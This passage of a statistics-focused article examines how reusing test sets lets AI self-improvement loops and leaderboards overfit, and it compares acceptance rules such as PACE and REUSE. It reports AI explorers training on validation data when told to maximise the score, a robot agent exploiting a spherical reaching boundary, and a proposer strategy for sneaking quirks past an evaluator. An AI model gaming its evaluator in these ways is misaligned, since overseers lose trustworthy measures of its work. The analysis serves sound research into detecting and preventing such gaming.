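Another explanation is that ordinary analysts don't behave like the adversaries in the proofs. The majority vote, for instance, requires someone to remember the results of 100 old submissions and give them equal weight. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies analysts with recency bias, who give more weight to recent results, or anchoring bias, who stay close to their earlier conclusions. These analysts fall somewhere between those who ignore feedback and adversaries who exploit all of it.

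That may describe a human researcher better than a language model, which can reread the oldest scores as easily as the newest if it receives the full revision log. The model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, as Bertran and colleagues found when they told their agents to maximise the validation score at all costs.

### Reproducing a result from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues prefer the explanation that successful strategies in machine learning can be described briefly. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often keeps only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model, a training method and a few settings. If the test influenced the final model only through that list, the list could carry little information about the quirks of individual cases.

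The counting argument for limited feedback also applies here. If every description comes from a list fixed before anyone sees the validation cases, the bound for fixed candidates covers every model the descriptions could produce, and a shorter list gives a smaller margin of error.

Language models make the idea testable because, unlike people, they can start again with no memory of earlier work. Bertran and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus in three roles. An *explorer* tried up to several hundred training strategies on each task and saw each one's validation score. A *compressor* read the explorer's records and summarized them in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A *reproducer* then built a model from the summary and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation data.

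The eight tasks included image classification, predicting income from census records and training a small language model. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, the team tested whether a reproducer could match it. Reproducers came within 5% of 38 of the 41 new best scores, with either length of summary. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

A fresh agent might have found the same strategies without help, so the team also gave some reproducers an empty prompt. On the six tasks where they tried this, the results were close to the explorer's first attempt and well short of its later ones. In the language-model task, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. Reproducers still matched its result with a 16-token summary, but did much worse with an eight-token one, which left out details such as the batch size.

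Agreement within 5% is a loose standard. If the explorer's model is 94% accurate, a reproducer passes with 89.5%, so the comparison could miss several points of overfitting. The formal guarantee is also loose, with a margin of about 20 points for a 32-token summary, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases. More reassuringly, the explorers' models scored close to their validation scores on all eight tasks when tested on a third set of data that the explorers never saw.

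### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer received no scores, only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues ran each version of the search three times per task. In all eight tasks, explorers with this one-bit feedback performed as well as or slightly better on unseen data than those with full scores. The exact scores apparently added little useful information, probably because the strategies that mattered made large differences.

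One-bit feedback also allows a tighter guarantee. The team fixed a limit of 50 attempts and seven improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, patterns of earlier answers can lead to the seventh. For 5,000 validation cases, the bound gives a margin of 4.7 points at the seventh improvement and 2.4 at the first, with 95% confidence. A refinement for classification tasks narrowed the margins to 0.6–2.5 points. The measured scores on validation and unseen data differed by 0–1.9 points.

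The same calculation for the shop's 100 questions gives a margin of 33 points at the seventh improvement. The margin is already 17 points for the first version, before any selection, so coarse feedback can't make up for such a small test.

### A deliberately overfitted control

Bertran and colleagues tried to produce overfitted models, because the short-prompt test would mean little if such models passed it too. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise validation performance and gave it the validation examples. On several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 explorer, for example, had only 200 validation images, 10% of them mislabelled.

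The explorers soon trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. At each of these 38 points, fresh reproducers, now with 128-token summaries, failed to match the explorer's score. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 points, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

The control shows that the method catches gross overfitting. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch the kind the shop worries about, where nobody copies an answer and the score drifts upward over many small edits. Bertran and colleagues say they didn't mean to model every subtle form of overuse. They also can't rule out that Claude had memorised parts of these mostly public datasets during its original training, which would let information bypass both restrictions.

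Their explanation may not carry over to knowledge bases either. A capable model can rebuild a training strategy from 32 tokens because it already knows the field, but it can't work out a shop's delivery charges from general knowledge. The shop could run a version of the test by giving a fresh program the manual and a short note on how to write good entries. If the program scored far below the revised knowledge base, the difference would have come from something else, which might be real improvements that the note left out or might be luck.

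### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of its users, who write a question and choose between two anonymous answers. Because users keep supplying new questions, it should be harder to overfit than a fixed test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

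To see how much this could matter, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The difference is well within the margins of error, about 20 points either way, so choosing the higher-scoring copy would have improved the model's rank through luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

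With margins of that size, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points. If 27 identical entries each received a similar number of votes, the highest-scoring one would score about 21 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The simulated versions also differ in real quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. Singh and colleagues could not measure how much private testing had inflated any company's published score because they had no access to the private versions' scores.

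Of the questions the team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. In another experiment, the team trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On a test of difficult Arena questions, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, these two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9%, respectively.

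Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena, but a company that wants its model to please people like the Arena's users could call the same result a real improvement. The gain is misleading if someone reads it as a measure of general quality.

### Evolved harnesses

A *harness* is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a language model acts. Developers increasingly let a model revise its own harness, and this revision loop is closer to the shop's than a decade of work on ImageNet is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

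They first let each model revise its harness over five rounds and measured success on the same tasks that had guided the revisions. They then started again with the tasks split into three groups, using 45 to revise the harness, ten to choose the best version, and the remaining 34 to test that version.

| Model | Same 89 tasks, before and after | 34 unseen tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% → 73.0% | 63.3% → 64.5% |
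| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% → 78.6% | 72.1% → 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% → 57.4% | 54.4% → 53.0% |
| Average | 67.6% → 69.7% | 63.2% → 63.2% |

The study by Wang and colleagues gives no good evidence that the harness improved, but it also doesn't show that the harness overfitted, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the method is prone to severe overfitting. The average gain on the reused tasks was only 2.1 points, and with 34 tasks and two runs of each, the second comparison could easily miss a true gain of that size. The team also measured GPT-5.4 mini with its original harness twice on the same 89 tasks and got 59.4% and 56.9%, a difference of 2.5 points.

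Revising a harness gives a model several attempts at each task, and extra attempts help by themselves. For comparison, the team kept the original harness, let each model try every task five times, and used the task's own tests to pick a successful attempt. The average success rate was 82.0%. The harness-revision method reached 79.0%, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Developers who report only the second kind of figure may credit the revisions with gains that came from extra attempts.

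The results were different for long computer games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote themselves new tools, such as one for comparing successive screens. These games left a lot of room for improvement, and the gains were large enough that noise is unlikely to explain them. Each harness served only the game it was written for, and the aim was to do well at that game, so the team had no unseen games on which to test whether the revisions would help elsewhere.

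### What studies of self-improving systems report

Readers can judge how common overfitting is in such loops only from what the developers measured. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 54 of the 90 studies that describe themselves as recursive self-improvement (the 60% mentioned earlier) tested their systems on tasks not used for selection. Among the remaining 36 studies, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to make choices, such as which version to report, and nine had no evaluation beyond the development tasks. The other 13 used held-out tasks for only part of the main result or didn't explain how the tasks related to the loop.

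Only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) ran the full loop at least twice and audited each result. A single audited run can show that the final system is better than its starting point, but not whether another run of the loop would also produce a good system.

These counts are probably too generous, because they rest mostly on a language model's coding. A human also coded a sample, and a third reader, who didn't know which codes were whose, sided with the human in 174 of the 177 disagreements. Of the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, about ten (45%) evaluated on tasks unused for selection and about three (14%) audited two or more full runs. These percentages are imprecise because the studies are so few. The search was by phrase, so it also missed similar loops under other names. Chen and colleagues separately checked 20 better-known works, most of which their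 search had missed, and found a similar pattern.

Of the 90 studies with an audit, 64 didn't report development and audit scores in a form that would show a difference, so overfitting may not be visible even in a study that had an audit. Among all 114 studies that met the census's criteria, 24 reported development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. In six of those 24, the gains that didn't fully carry over came from a comparison method or a rejected version, not the study's proposed system.

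Some results closely fit the winner's curse. In a re-evaluation of 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor, 19 had a first score above the average of their later scores. Other gains partly carried over to other tests. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which rewrites a coding agent, raised the agent's accuracy on 60 development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the rewritten agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so the smaller gains don't measure overfitting alone. In a controlled study of skills that agents wrote for themselves, 9 of the 11 skills chosen on validation data also improved the test result.

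### When to expect little overfitting

Large real gains on a large test are the best protection against overfitting. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a score on ImageNet's 50,000 test images is about 0.2 percentage points, while the models that Recht and colleagues compared differed by tens of points. On the shop's test, by contrast, the noise is several times larger than the effect of a typical edit.

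Coarse feedback helps limit overfitting when the test is large enough. Bertran and colleagues' explorers needed only one bit of feedback per attempt, and every task had at least 5,000 validation cases. But with only 100 questions, feedback of "better" or "not better" was enough for the one-topic loop's score to drift. A list of failed questions makes overfitting worse because the proposer can aim its next edit at those questions.

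How much the system can grow also matters. The standard guarantee for a learner is that, with enough data, it will come close to the best predictor available to it, whatever the data look like. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible its available predictors can become. A knowledge base that can add a special entry for every failed question has no such limit. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much a particular knowledge base will overfit.

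These measurements don't cover loops that run hundreds of rounds against dozens of cases, as many revision loops do. Bertran and colleagues ran hundreds of rounds against thousands of cases, and used validation sets of a few hundred only when the explorer could see the answers. Wang and colleagues used dozens of cases but ran only five rounds. If such a loop also shows the proposer each failure, the mild overfitting found on ImageNet and Kaggle is a poor guide. The earlier calculations for a 100-question test, which gave 11 to 15 points of spurious gain after 99 useless proposals, are closer to its situation.

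## Rules for accepting revisions when the test is reused

The mild overfitting found on large public benchmarks doesn't justify keeping the shop's simple acceptance rule, because the shop makes many small edits and has only 100 questions. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed stricter rules, which differ in their guarantees, assumptions and required number of questions. These rules address luck and, in some cases, adaptive dependence, but none protects against a biased answer key like the one that rewarded the shop's third edit.

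The rules are easiest to compare if the grader marks each answer right or wrong. A candidate *wins* a question if it gets it right and the current version gets it wrong, and *loses* a question in the opposite case. Only wins and losses help decide which version is better.

### Keeping any change that raises the score

Under the simple rule, the shop runs the candidate on the evaluation set and keeps it if it wins more questions than it loses. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and describes it as near-universal among self-revising agents. The rule needs only one run of the test per candidate, and it catches small real gains that stricter rules miss. But it guarantees only that the score on these questions will never fall. A useless edit can pass with just one lucky win, and the loop that rewrote one topic at a time accepted about 15 useless edits this way.

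### Using new questions for every change

A fresh evaluation set in every round removes adaptive dependence, so the shop can apply an ordinary statistical test to each change.

This takes a lot of questions. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, and the shop wants an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 2 points and at most a 5% chance of accepting a useless change. Each test then needs about 1,500 questions, and 100 rounds need about 155,000. But the 5% limit applies to each change, so the shop could still accept five out of 100 useless changes on average. ZayxShawn objects that an autonomous agent rarely has a stream of fresh labelled data.

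### Dividing the allowance for error

The Bonferroni correction lets the shop use the same questions throughout. It divides the 5% among the 100 candidates, so each has to pass at the 0.05% level, and the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most 5%. The number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gain rises from about 1,500 to about 4,300, which is still far fewer than 155,000.

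The correction can fail if earlier results shape later candidates, as it did for the majority vote among random guesses.

ZayxShawn also objects that the shop has to know the number of tests in advance, and that the correction is so strict that it misses real gains. Giving the tests unequal shares solves the first problem. If test number $t$ gets a share of $1/[t(t+1)]$, the shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, and they never add up to more than one, however many tests the shop runs. But this makes the second problem worse, since the hundredth test gets only about a hundredth of what an equal division among 100 tests would give it.

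### Thresholdout

Another approach is to control what the proposer learns from the test. In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues describe a method called Thresholdout, which uses two sets of cases. The proposer can study the development set freely but can reach the evaluation set only through a program that works as follows:

1. The program scores the new version on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the development score. The proposer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
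3. If they differ by more, the version has probably overfitted to the development set. The program returns the evaluation score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The noise gives the method *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one case in the evaluation set would hardly change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal very little about individual cases.

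To keep $m$ answers within $\tau$ of the true values with probability $1-\beta$ until the budget $B$ runs out, Thresholdout needs a number of evaluation cases of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\sqrt{B}$$

apart from a smaller logarithmic factor. The first part is what $m$ questions fixed in advance would need. Adaptive questions cost extra only when they overfit, so a careful developer can ask a very large number of them.

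With the constants in the proof, getting 100 answers accurate to within 10 points, at 95% confidence and with a budget of five, would require about seven million evaluation cases. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and they chose much looser settings for their own experiment.

That experiment used 10,000 development cases and 10,000 evaluation cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 with the strongest correlations in the development set. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on new data. When the analyst could use the evaluation set only through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to it, and the reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, the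 size of the threshold. In a second version, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, which allowed an accuracy of about 61% at best, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment shows that the method can work with far fewer cases than the proof requires, at least against this one analyst. A tolerance of 4 points is too coarse for the shop, because each of its edits gained less than 2 points.

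### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It rounds the first score to a multiple of a fixed step, such as 5 points, and displays it. It replaces the displayed score only when a later entry beats it by more than a step, and rounds the new score the same way. They also describe a version with no fixed step, in which an entry must beat the best one so far by more than the sampling error of the difference between their scores.

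This defeats the majority vote among random guesses. Suppose an analyst submits 100 random lists of guesses for 1,000 coin-flip labels, and the leaderboard shows 50% after the first. The displayed score changes only if a later list scores above 55%, and the chance that any of the remaining 99 does is less than 10%. The analyst therefore usually can't tell which lists scored above 50%, and combining lists without knowing this gains nothing.

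Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the displayed score stays within an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the best true score so far, for $k$ adaptive entries and $n$ cases. Each improvement must exceed the step, so a 5-point step allows at most about 20 improvements. The leaderboard therefore has few possible histories, and the counting argument for limited feedback applies. But halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for candidates fixed in advance.

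A loop could use the Ladder as its acceptance rule by keeping only versions that change the displayed score. The shop's three edits gained 4 points in total, so with a 5-point step the leaderboard would still show the starting score of 70.

### One-bit feedback and the tree of histories

The evaluator can also withhold scores and announce only whether it accepted the change. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study this arrangement for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The US Food and Drug Administration, where several of them work, has considered letting manufacturers update machine-learning devices after approval, and large medical test sets are hard to collect.

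If everything that shapes the proposals is fixed except the test decisions, the developer has one possible first change, two possible second changes (one if the first is accepted and one if it is rejected), four possible third changes, and so on. Over $T$ rounds, these form a tree of $2^T - 1$ possible changes. The developer will propose only the changes along one path, but by the same counting argument, a correction that covers every change in the tree also covers any adaptive path. It limits the chance of accepting even one bad change in the run.

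Ten rounds allow 1,023 possible changes. If the 5% is divided equally among them, a candidate with no losses needs at least 15 wins to pass. With 100 rounds, even a candidate that won all 100 of the shop's questions would fail.

If acceptances are rare, most of the tree of possible histories is irrelevant. *SparseValidate*, the second method in Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper, stops the process after a fixed number of answers of one kind. For example, a limit of four acceptances in 100 rounds leaves only about 4 million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible histories.

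Feng and colleagues save more by reusing parts of the allowance. In their *graphical procedures*, every possible change starts with a share of the 5%. When the evaluator accepts a change, its share passes to changes further along the same path, in proportions that the developer has chosen. Formally, if change $j$ passes, the share of a later change $k$ grows from $w_k$ to

$$w_k + g_{jk}\,w_j$$

where $g_{jk}$ is the proportion of $j$'s share that goes to $k$.

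With three rounds and seven possible changes, dividing the 5% equally puts the first test at the 0.71% level. If the change passes and its whole share moves to the next one, the second test is at 1.43%, and after another pass the third is at 2.14%. A developer who is confident that every change will pass can instead put the full 5% on the first change and move all of it to the next after each pass. Each test is then at the 5% level until a change fails, after which nothing is left for later changes.

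Feng and colleagues also designed two procedures that account for similarities between successive versions. One requires the developer to specify a hypothetical series of updates in advance and compares it with the real series. They report that their procedures controlled the error rate and accepted substantially more good changes than earlier methods. The procedures are most useful where good changes are common, as they may be for a carefully developed medical device. When most proposals fail, there are few successes and so little error allowance to pass on to later tests.

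### PACE: betting on each candidate

ZayxShawn's own rule, PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), is designed to need fewer questions. It runs the candidate and the current version on the same questions, one after another, and ignores those on which they agree. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of beating the current version on each remaining question.

The rule treats these questions as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of $E = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate each time:

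$$E \leftarrow E\,\big(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\big)$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. That takes eight straight wins, or ten wins and one loss. If the questions run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

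Statisticians call this kind of running wealth an *e-process*. Fair or unfavourable bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that they ever turn 1 into 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds no matter when the tester stops, so PACE can accept a clearly better candidate early and save the remaining questions. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the tester checks the result after every question and stops when it looks good.

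The guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, as ZayxShawn states. If 100 useless candidates each had the full 5% chance of being accepted, the loop would accept five on average and almost certainly at least one.

PACE can also miss real improvements. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements. A better candidate that wins 60% of them would fail to be accepted more than half the time, however many questions the shop had. With smaller bets, PACE would eventually detect the improvement, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ even a perfect candidate would need 17 straight wins.

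ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models that solved school math problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The acceptance rule used 40 problems, and an audit of every accepted edit used 120 others. In the controlled setting, the instructions began with a deliberately harmful line, so each run contained one large real improvement.

| Model and rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances | Gain in accuracy |
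|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

These are averages over five runs. The 20-point advantage with the larger model is uncertain because the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE, though with the smaller model PACE stopped early and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were false.

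A second setting had no planted fault, and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit labelled 72 to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted one change across three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. The 33% false rate reported for the smaller models implies that both accepted changes were false.

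The audit was noisy. If two equally good versions disagree on 10% of problems, the difference between their scores on 120 problems has a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points, so the audit could easily mislabel a small improvement. The large difference in the number of accepted changes is more convincing than the exact percentages.

### REUSE: an allowance for every possible history

Sun and colleagues' rule, REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), is designed to provide a guarantee for the whole run. It combines the tree of histories with a strict test. Before the loop starts, someone draws an evaluation set that was not used in development. In each round, the proposer submits up to $K$ candidates, which it can design using any development data, and the evaluator reports only which candidates it accepted, if any.

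The evaluator compares each candidate with the current version by a *sign test*. If the candidate wins $n_+$ of $M$ disagreements, the test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well:

$$\Pr\{\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\}$$

The candidate passes if this probability is small enough, and if several pass, the evaluator accepts the one with the largest measured gain. In round $t$, after $p$ earlier acceptances, the allowance for error for each candidate is

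$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{w_t\, v_p\, \alpha}{\binom{t-1}{p}\cdot K^{p}\cdot K}$$

The denominator counts comparisons. There are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to choose the rounds of the earlier acceptances, $K^p$ ways to choose the winning candidates, and $K$ candidates in the current round. The weights $w_t = 1/[t(t+1)]$ and $v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]$ spread the total allowance $\alpha$ over all rounds and acceptance counts, so the loop can run indefinitely.

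Take round 10 with two earlier acceptances, eight candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$. The weights are 1/110 and 1/12. The two acceptances could have fallen in 36 pairs of rounds, and $8^3$ is 512, so

$$\delta_{10,2} = \frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 36 \times 512} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

This is about two in a billion. Sun and colleagues use half of it for the sign test and the other half to calculate a minimum size for the improvement. To pass the sign test at one in a billion, a candidate needs 30 wins and no losses, or 80 wins in 100 disagreements.

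The table compares the evidence that a candidate needs under different rules, all with $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Rule | Wins needed with no losses | Wins needed in 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 1 | 51 |
| One sign test at the 5% level | 5 | 59 |
| PACE, if it has not already accepted | 8 | 66 |
| Bonferroni, 1,600 comparisons | 15 | 71 |
| REUSE, round 1 with 8 candidates | 11 | 67 |
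| REUSE, round 10 after 2 acceptances | 30 | 80 |

In return, REUSE guarantees at least a 95% probability that every accepted change in the run is a true improvement. Choosing one candidate on development data before each test reduces $K$ to 1. A candidate in round 10 then needs 21 straight wins to be accepted.

Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect as

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

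where $d$ is again the disagreement rate. For the round-10 example with 10% disagreement, this is about 4.5 points with 2,000 questions and 2 points with 10,000. With the shop's 100 questions, an edit that changed the outcome on fewer than 30 of them could never pass at that stage.

Sun and colleagues argue that this strictness is partly unavoidable. They describe a proposer that sees only the decisions but can still get past a less strict rule. In each round, it attaches a random quirk to a small real improvement. The evaluator tends to accept the combination when its questions happen to favour the quirk, so the list of acceptances shows which quirks suit the test. The proposer then combines those quirks into one candidate that scores well with no real improvement. To stop this attack, the required evidence has to grow with the number of past acceptances, at roughly the rate built into REUSE.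 The proof covers a particular class of rules and uses graded scores, so it doesn't show that every pass/fail rule has to be this strict.

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting which kind of trees grow on a plot of land. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a prediction program. The researchers did 30 runs of 200 rounds with an evaluation set of 2,000 cases, and another 30 with 10,000 cases. They used a separate 50,000 cases to check whether each accepted change was really an improvement.

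| Rule | False / all acceptances, 2,000 cases | Final gain, points | False / all acceptances, 10,000 cases | Final gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

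The Elite method, which edits one of the four best-scoring versions so far, had the highest share of false acceptances (20.7%). The PACE-style rule applied a paired test at the 5% level to the full evaluation set, so it wasn't PACE itself and didn't use betting.

REUSE made no false acceptances and matched the final performance of the best rules, but it differed from them in more than its acceptance rule, because the proposer first improved a draft on 20,000 development cases and submitted it only when it did well there. In ten later runs, REUSE tested only about four candidates per run on the evaluation set. Six of the 60 main runs gained 9 to 11 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44, which suggests that the draft helped the proposer search better. When Sun and colleagues removed the draft stage and tested one candidate in every round, the loop still made no false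 acceptances, but with 2,000 cases it accepted only about one change per run, down from three.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of the final test. With only 500 development cases and a lenient first screening, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were not improvements and accepted 47 that were. The same loop without the final test accepted six false improvements in ten runs.

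REUSE also calculates a guaranteed minimum for the total gain, which was well below the real gain. With 10,000 cases, the real gain was 7.2 points, while a direct comparison of the final and starting versions guaranteed 5.3 on average, and adding up the guarantees for the separate steps gave 2.7.

### Does adaptive dependence invalidate the test?

PACE and REUSE both compare wins with losses, but their designers disagree about what happens when earlier results have shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn calls adaptivity across the loop "an empirical matter, not a theoretical claim", and argues that testing every candidate strictly limits the harm in practice. A version of the test with a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes rejected the one real improvement. Sun and colleagues argue that the test assumes a useless candidate is equally likely to win or lose each question on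 which the two versions differ. This assumption fails when the candidate was designed from earlier results on the same questions, because its designer already knows something about how those questions turn out.

The majority vote shows that Sun and colleagues are right about the mathematics. PACE doesn't restrict what the proposer sees. Suppose a proposer sees how 1,000 random lists score on 1,000 coin-flip labels and combines the lists by majority vote. The vote scores about 79% on the test, so it would be right in nearly four out of five disagreements with a version that guesses at random. PACE would almost certainly accept it, even though both versions are right half the time on new labels. The 5% limit doesn't apply to a candidate made this way.

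The experiments, however, give ZayxShawn some support. On Covertype, the Bonferroni-style rule made no false acceptances in 60 runs, even though it ignored adaptive dependence and let the proposer see its scores. The PACE-style rule made seven out of 436. Most of the false acceptances under the looser rules therefore seem to have come from ordinary luck, which a moderately strict test removes. The results don't show that REUSE needed to allow for every possible history.

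Covertype was also an easy case. The proposer could change at most two settings at a time, chosen from a short fixed list, and couldn't write anything aimed at an individual test case. Even the rules with the most false acceptances overstated their final gain by less than half a point on average. A capable model editing a knowledge base can add a sentence for every question it has seen fail, which allows much more adaptive dependence. The shop can't estimate how often that would happen from one classification task with one small proposer. The zero for REUSE is also somewhat uncertain, since 60 runs without a false acceptance are compatible with a rate of about one run in 20, the most the guarantee allows.

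PACE or a Bonferroni correction is a sensible choice for a short loop whose proposer receives no results from the evaluation set. If the proposer receives detailed results over many rounds, neither gives a reliable guarantee, and REUSE doesn't apply either, because it requires those results to stay hidden.

### Working without a list of failures

Hiding the results makes the proposer's work harder. A list of failed questions can lead to overfitting, but it is also the easiest way to find out what is wrong with a knowledge base. A proposer who learns only that the evaluator rejected an edit can't tell whether the edit was wrong, had too small an effect to detect, or made another answer worse.

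The experiments on Covertype hardly tested this drawback. REUSE hid the evaluation results, but the proposer still saw its accuracy on the 20,000 development cases and its error rates on 14 subgroups of them. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the explorers that did well with one bit of feedback also had training data. Both the proposer and these explorers could therefore learn about their mistakes from cases outside the evaluation set.

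The shop would need a second source of questions that the proposer could read freely, such as past customer complaints, because splitting its 100 questions in half would make the evaluation set even less able to detect improvements. The shop could then combine many edits into one draft, improve the draft using the complaints, and submit it as a single candidate, much as the proposer did on Covertype. A draft that corrects 30 answers might pass even though the 30 edits would all fail if submitted separately. But the test would check only the draft as a whole, so a false entry could pass along with 29 good ones.

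## When the evaluator itself is wrong

Strict acceptance rules require stronger evidence that a score has really risen, but a score can rise reliably and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the shop had 1,000 questions instead of 100, with answer keys in the same short style. About 120 of them would be about how long customers have to return something. Edit 3, which dropped the word "unopened", would get a higher word-overlap score than Edit 2 on all 120 and a lower score on none of the others. If a higher score counts as a win, Edit 3 would pass every sign test compared earlier, including REUSE in round 10, which needed 30 straight wins. The extra questions would therefore make the shop more confident in a bad edit.

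### Bias and sampling error

Adding questions reduces *sampling error* but not *evaluator bias*, the error that would remain even if the set contained every question its makers could have drawn or written in the same way. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation of the shop's score would fall from 4.6 points to 0.46.

A bias that is the same for every version cancels out when an acceptance rule compares two of them. Bias that differs between versions is harmful because the loop then tends to keep the versions that its evaluator overrates.

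From the start to Edit 3, the shop's score rose by 4 points and the true value fell by 3, leaving a gap of 7 points. Four of these came from the short answer key and three from the missing questions about opened goods. If the test missed that topic by chance, a fresh random draw of customers' questions would on average remove those three points from the gap, provided the grader marked the answers correctly. If the person who wrote the test never thought of opened goods, more questions from the same person would leave the gap at 7.

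Real answer keys have doubtful entries too. *AdaptEvo* (2026) trains a model to moderate posts under written rules, using 3,395 posts labelled by four people, who disagreed on 20.9% of them. A language model that checked each official label against the rules and evidence rated 13.7% of the labels unsupported and another 19.4% ambiguous, though its ratings may also be wrong. When training rewarded only agreement with the official labels, the reward rose but accuracy on posts from a later period declined, ending at 51.9%, below the untrained model's 53.3%. The rules had changed by then, so the doubtful labels may not be the main cause. A version that relied less on doubtful labels and more on a model's assessment of the reasoning reached 55.2%.

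Held-out cases don't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the job it was meant to learn. The evaluator for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

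The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

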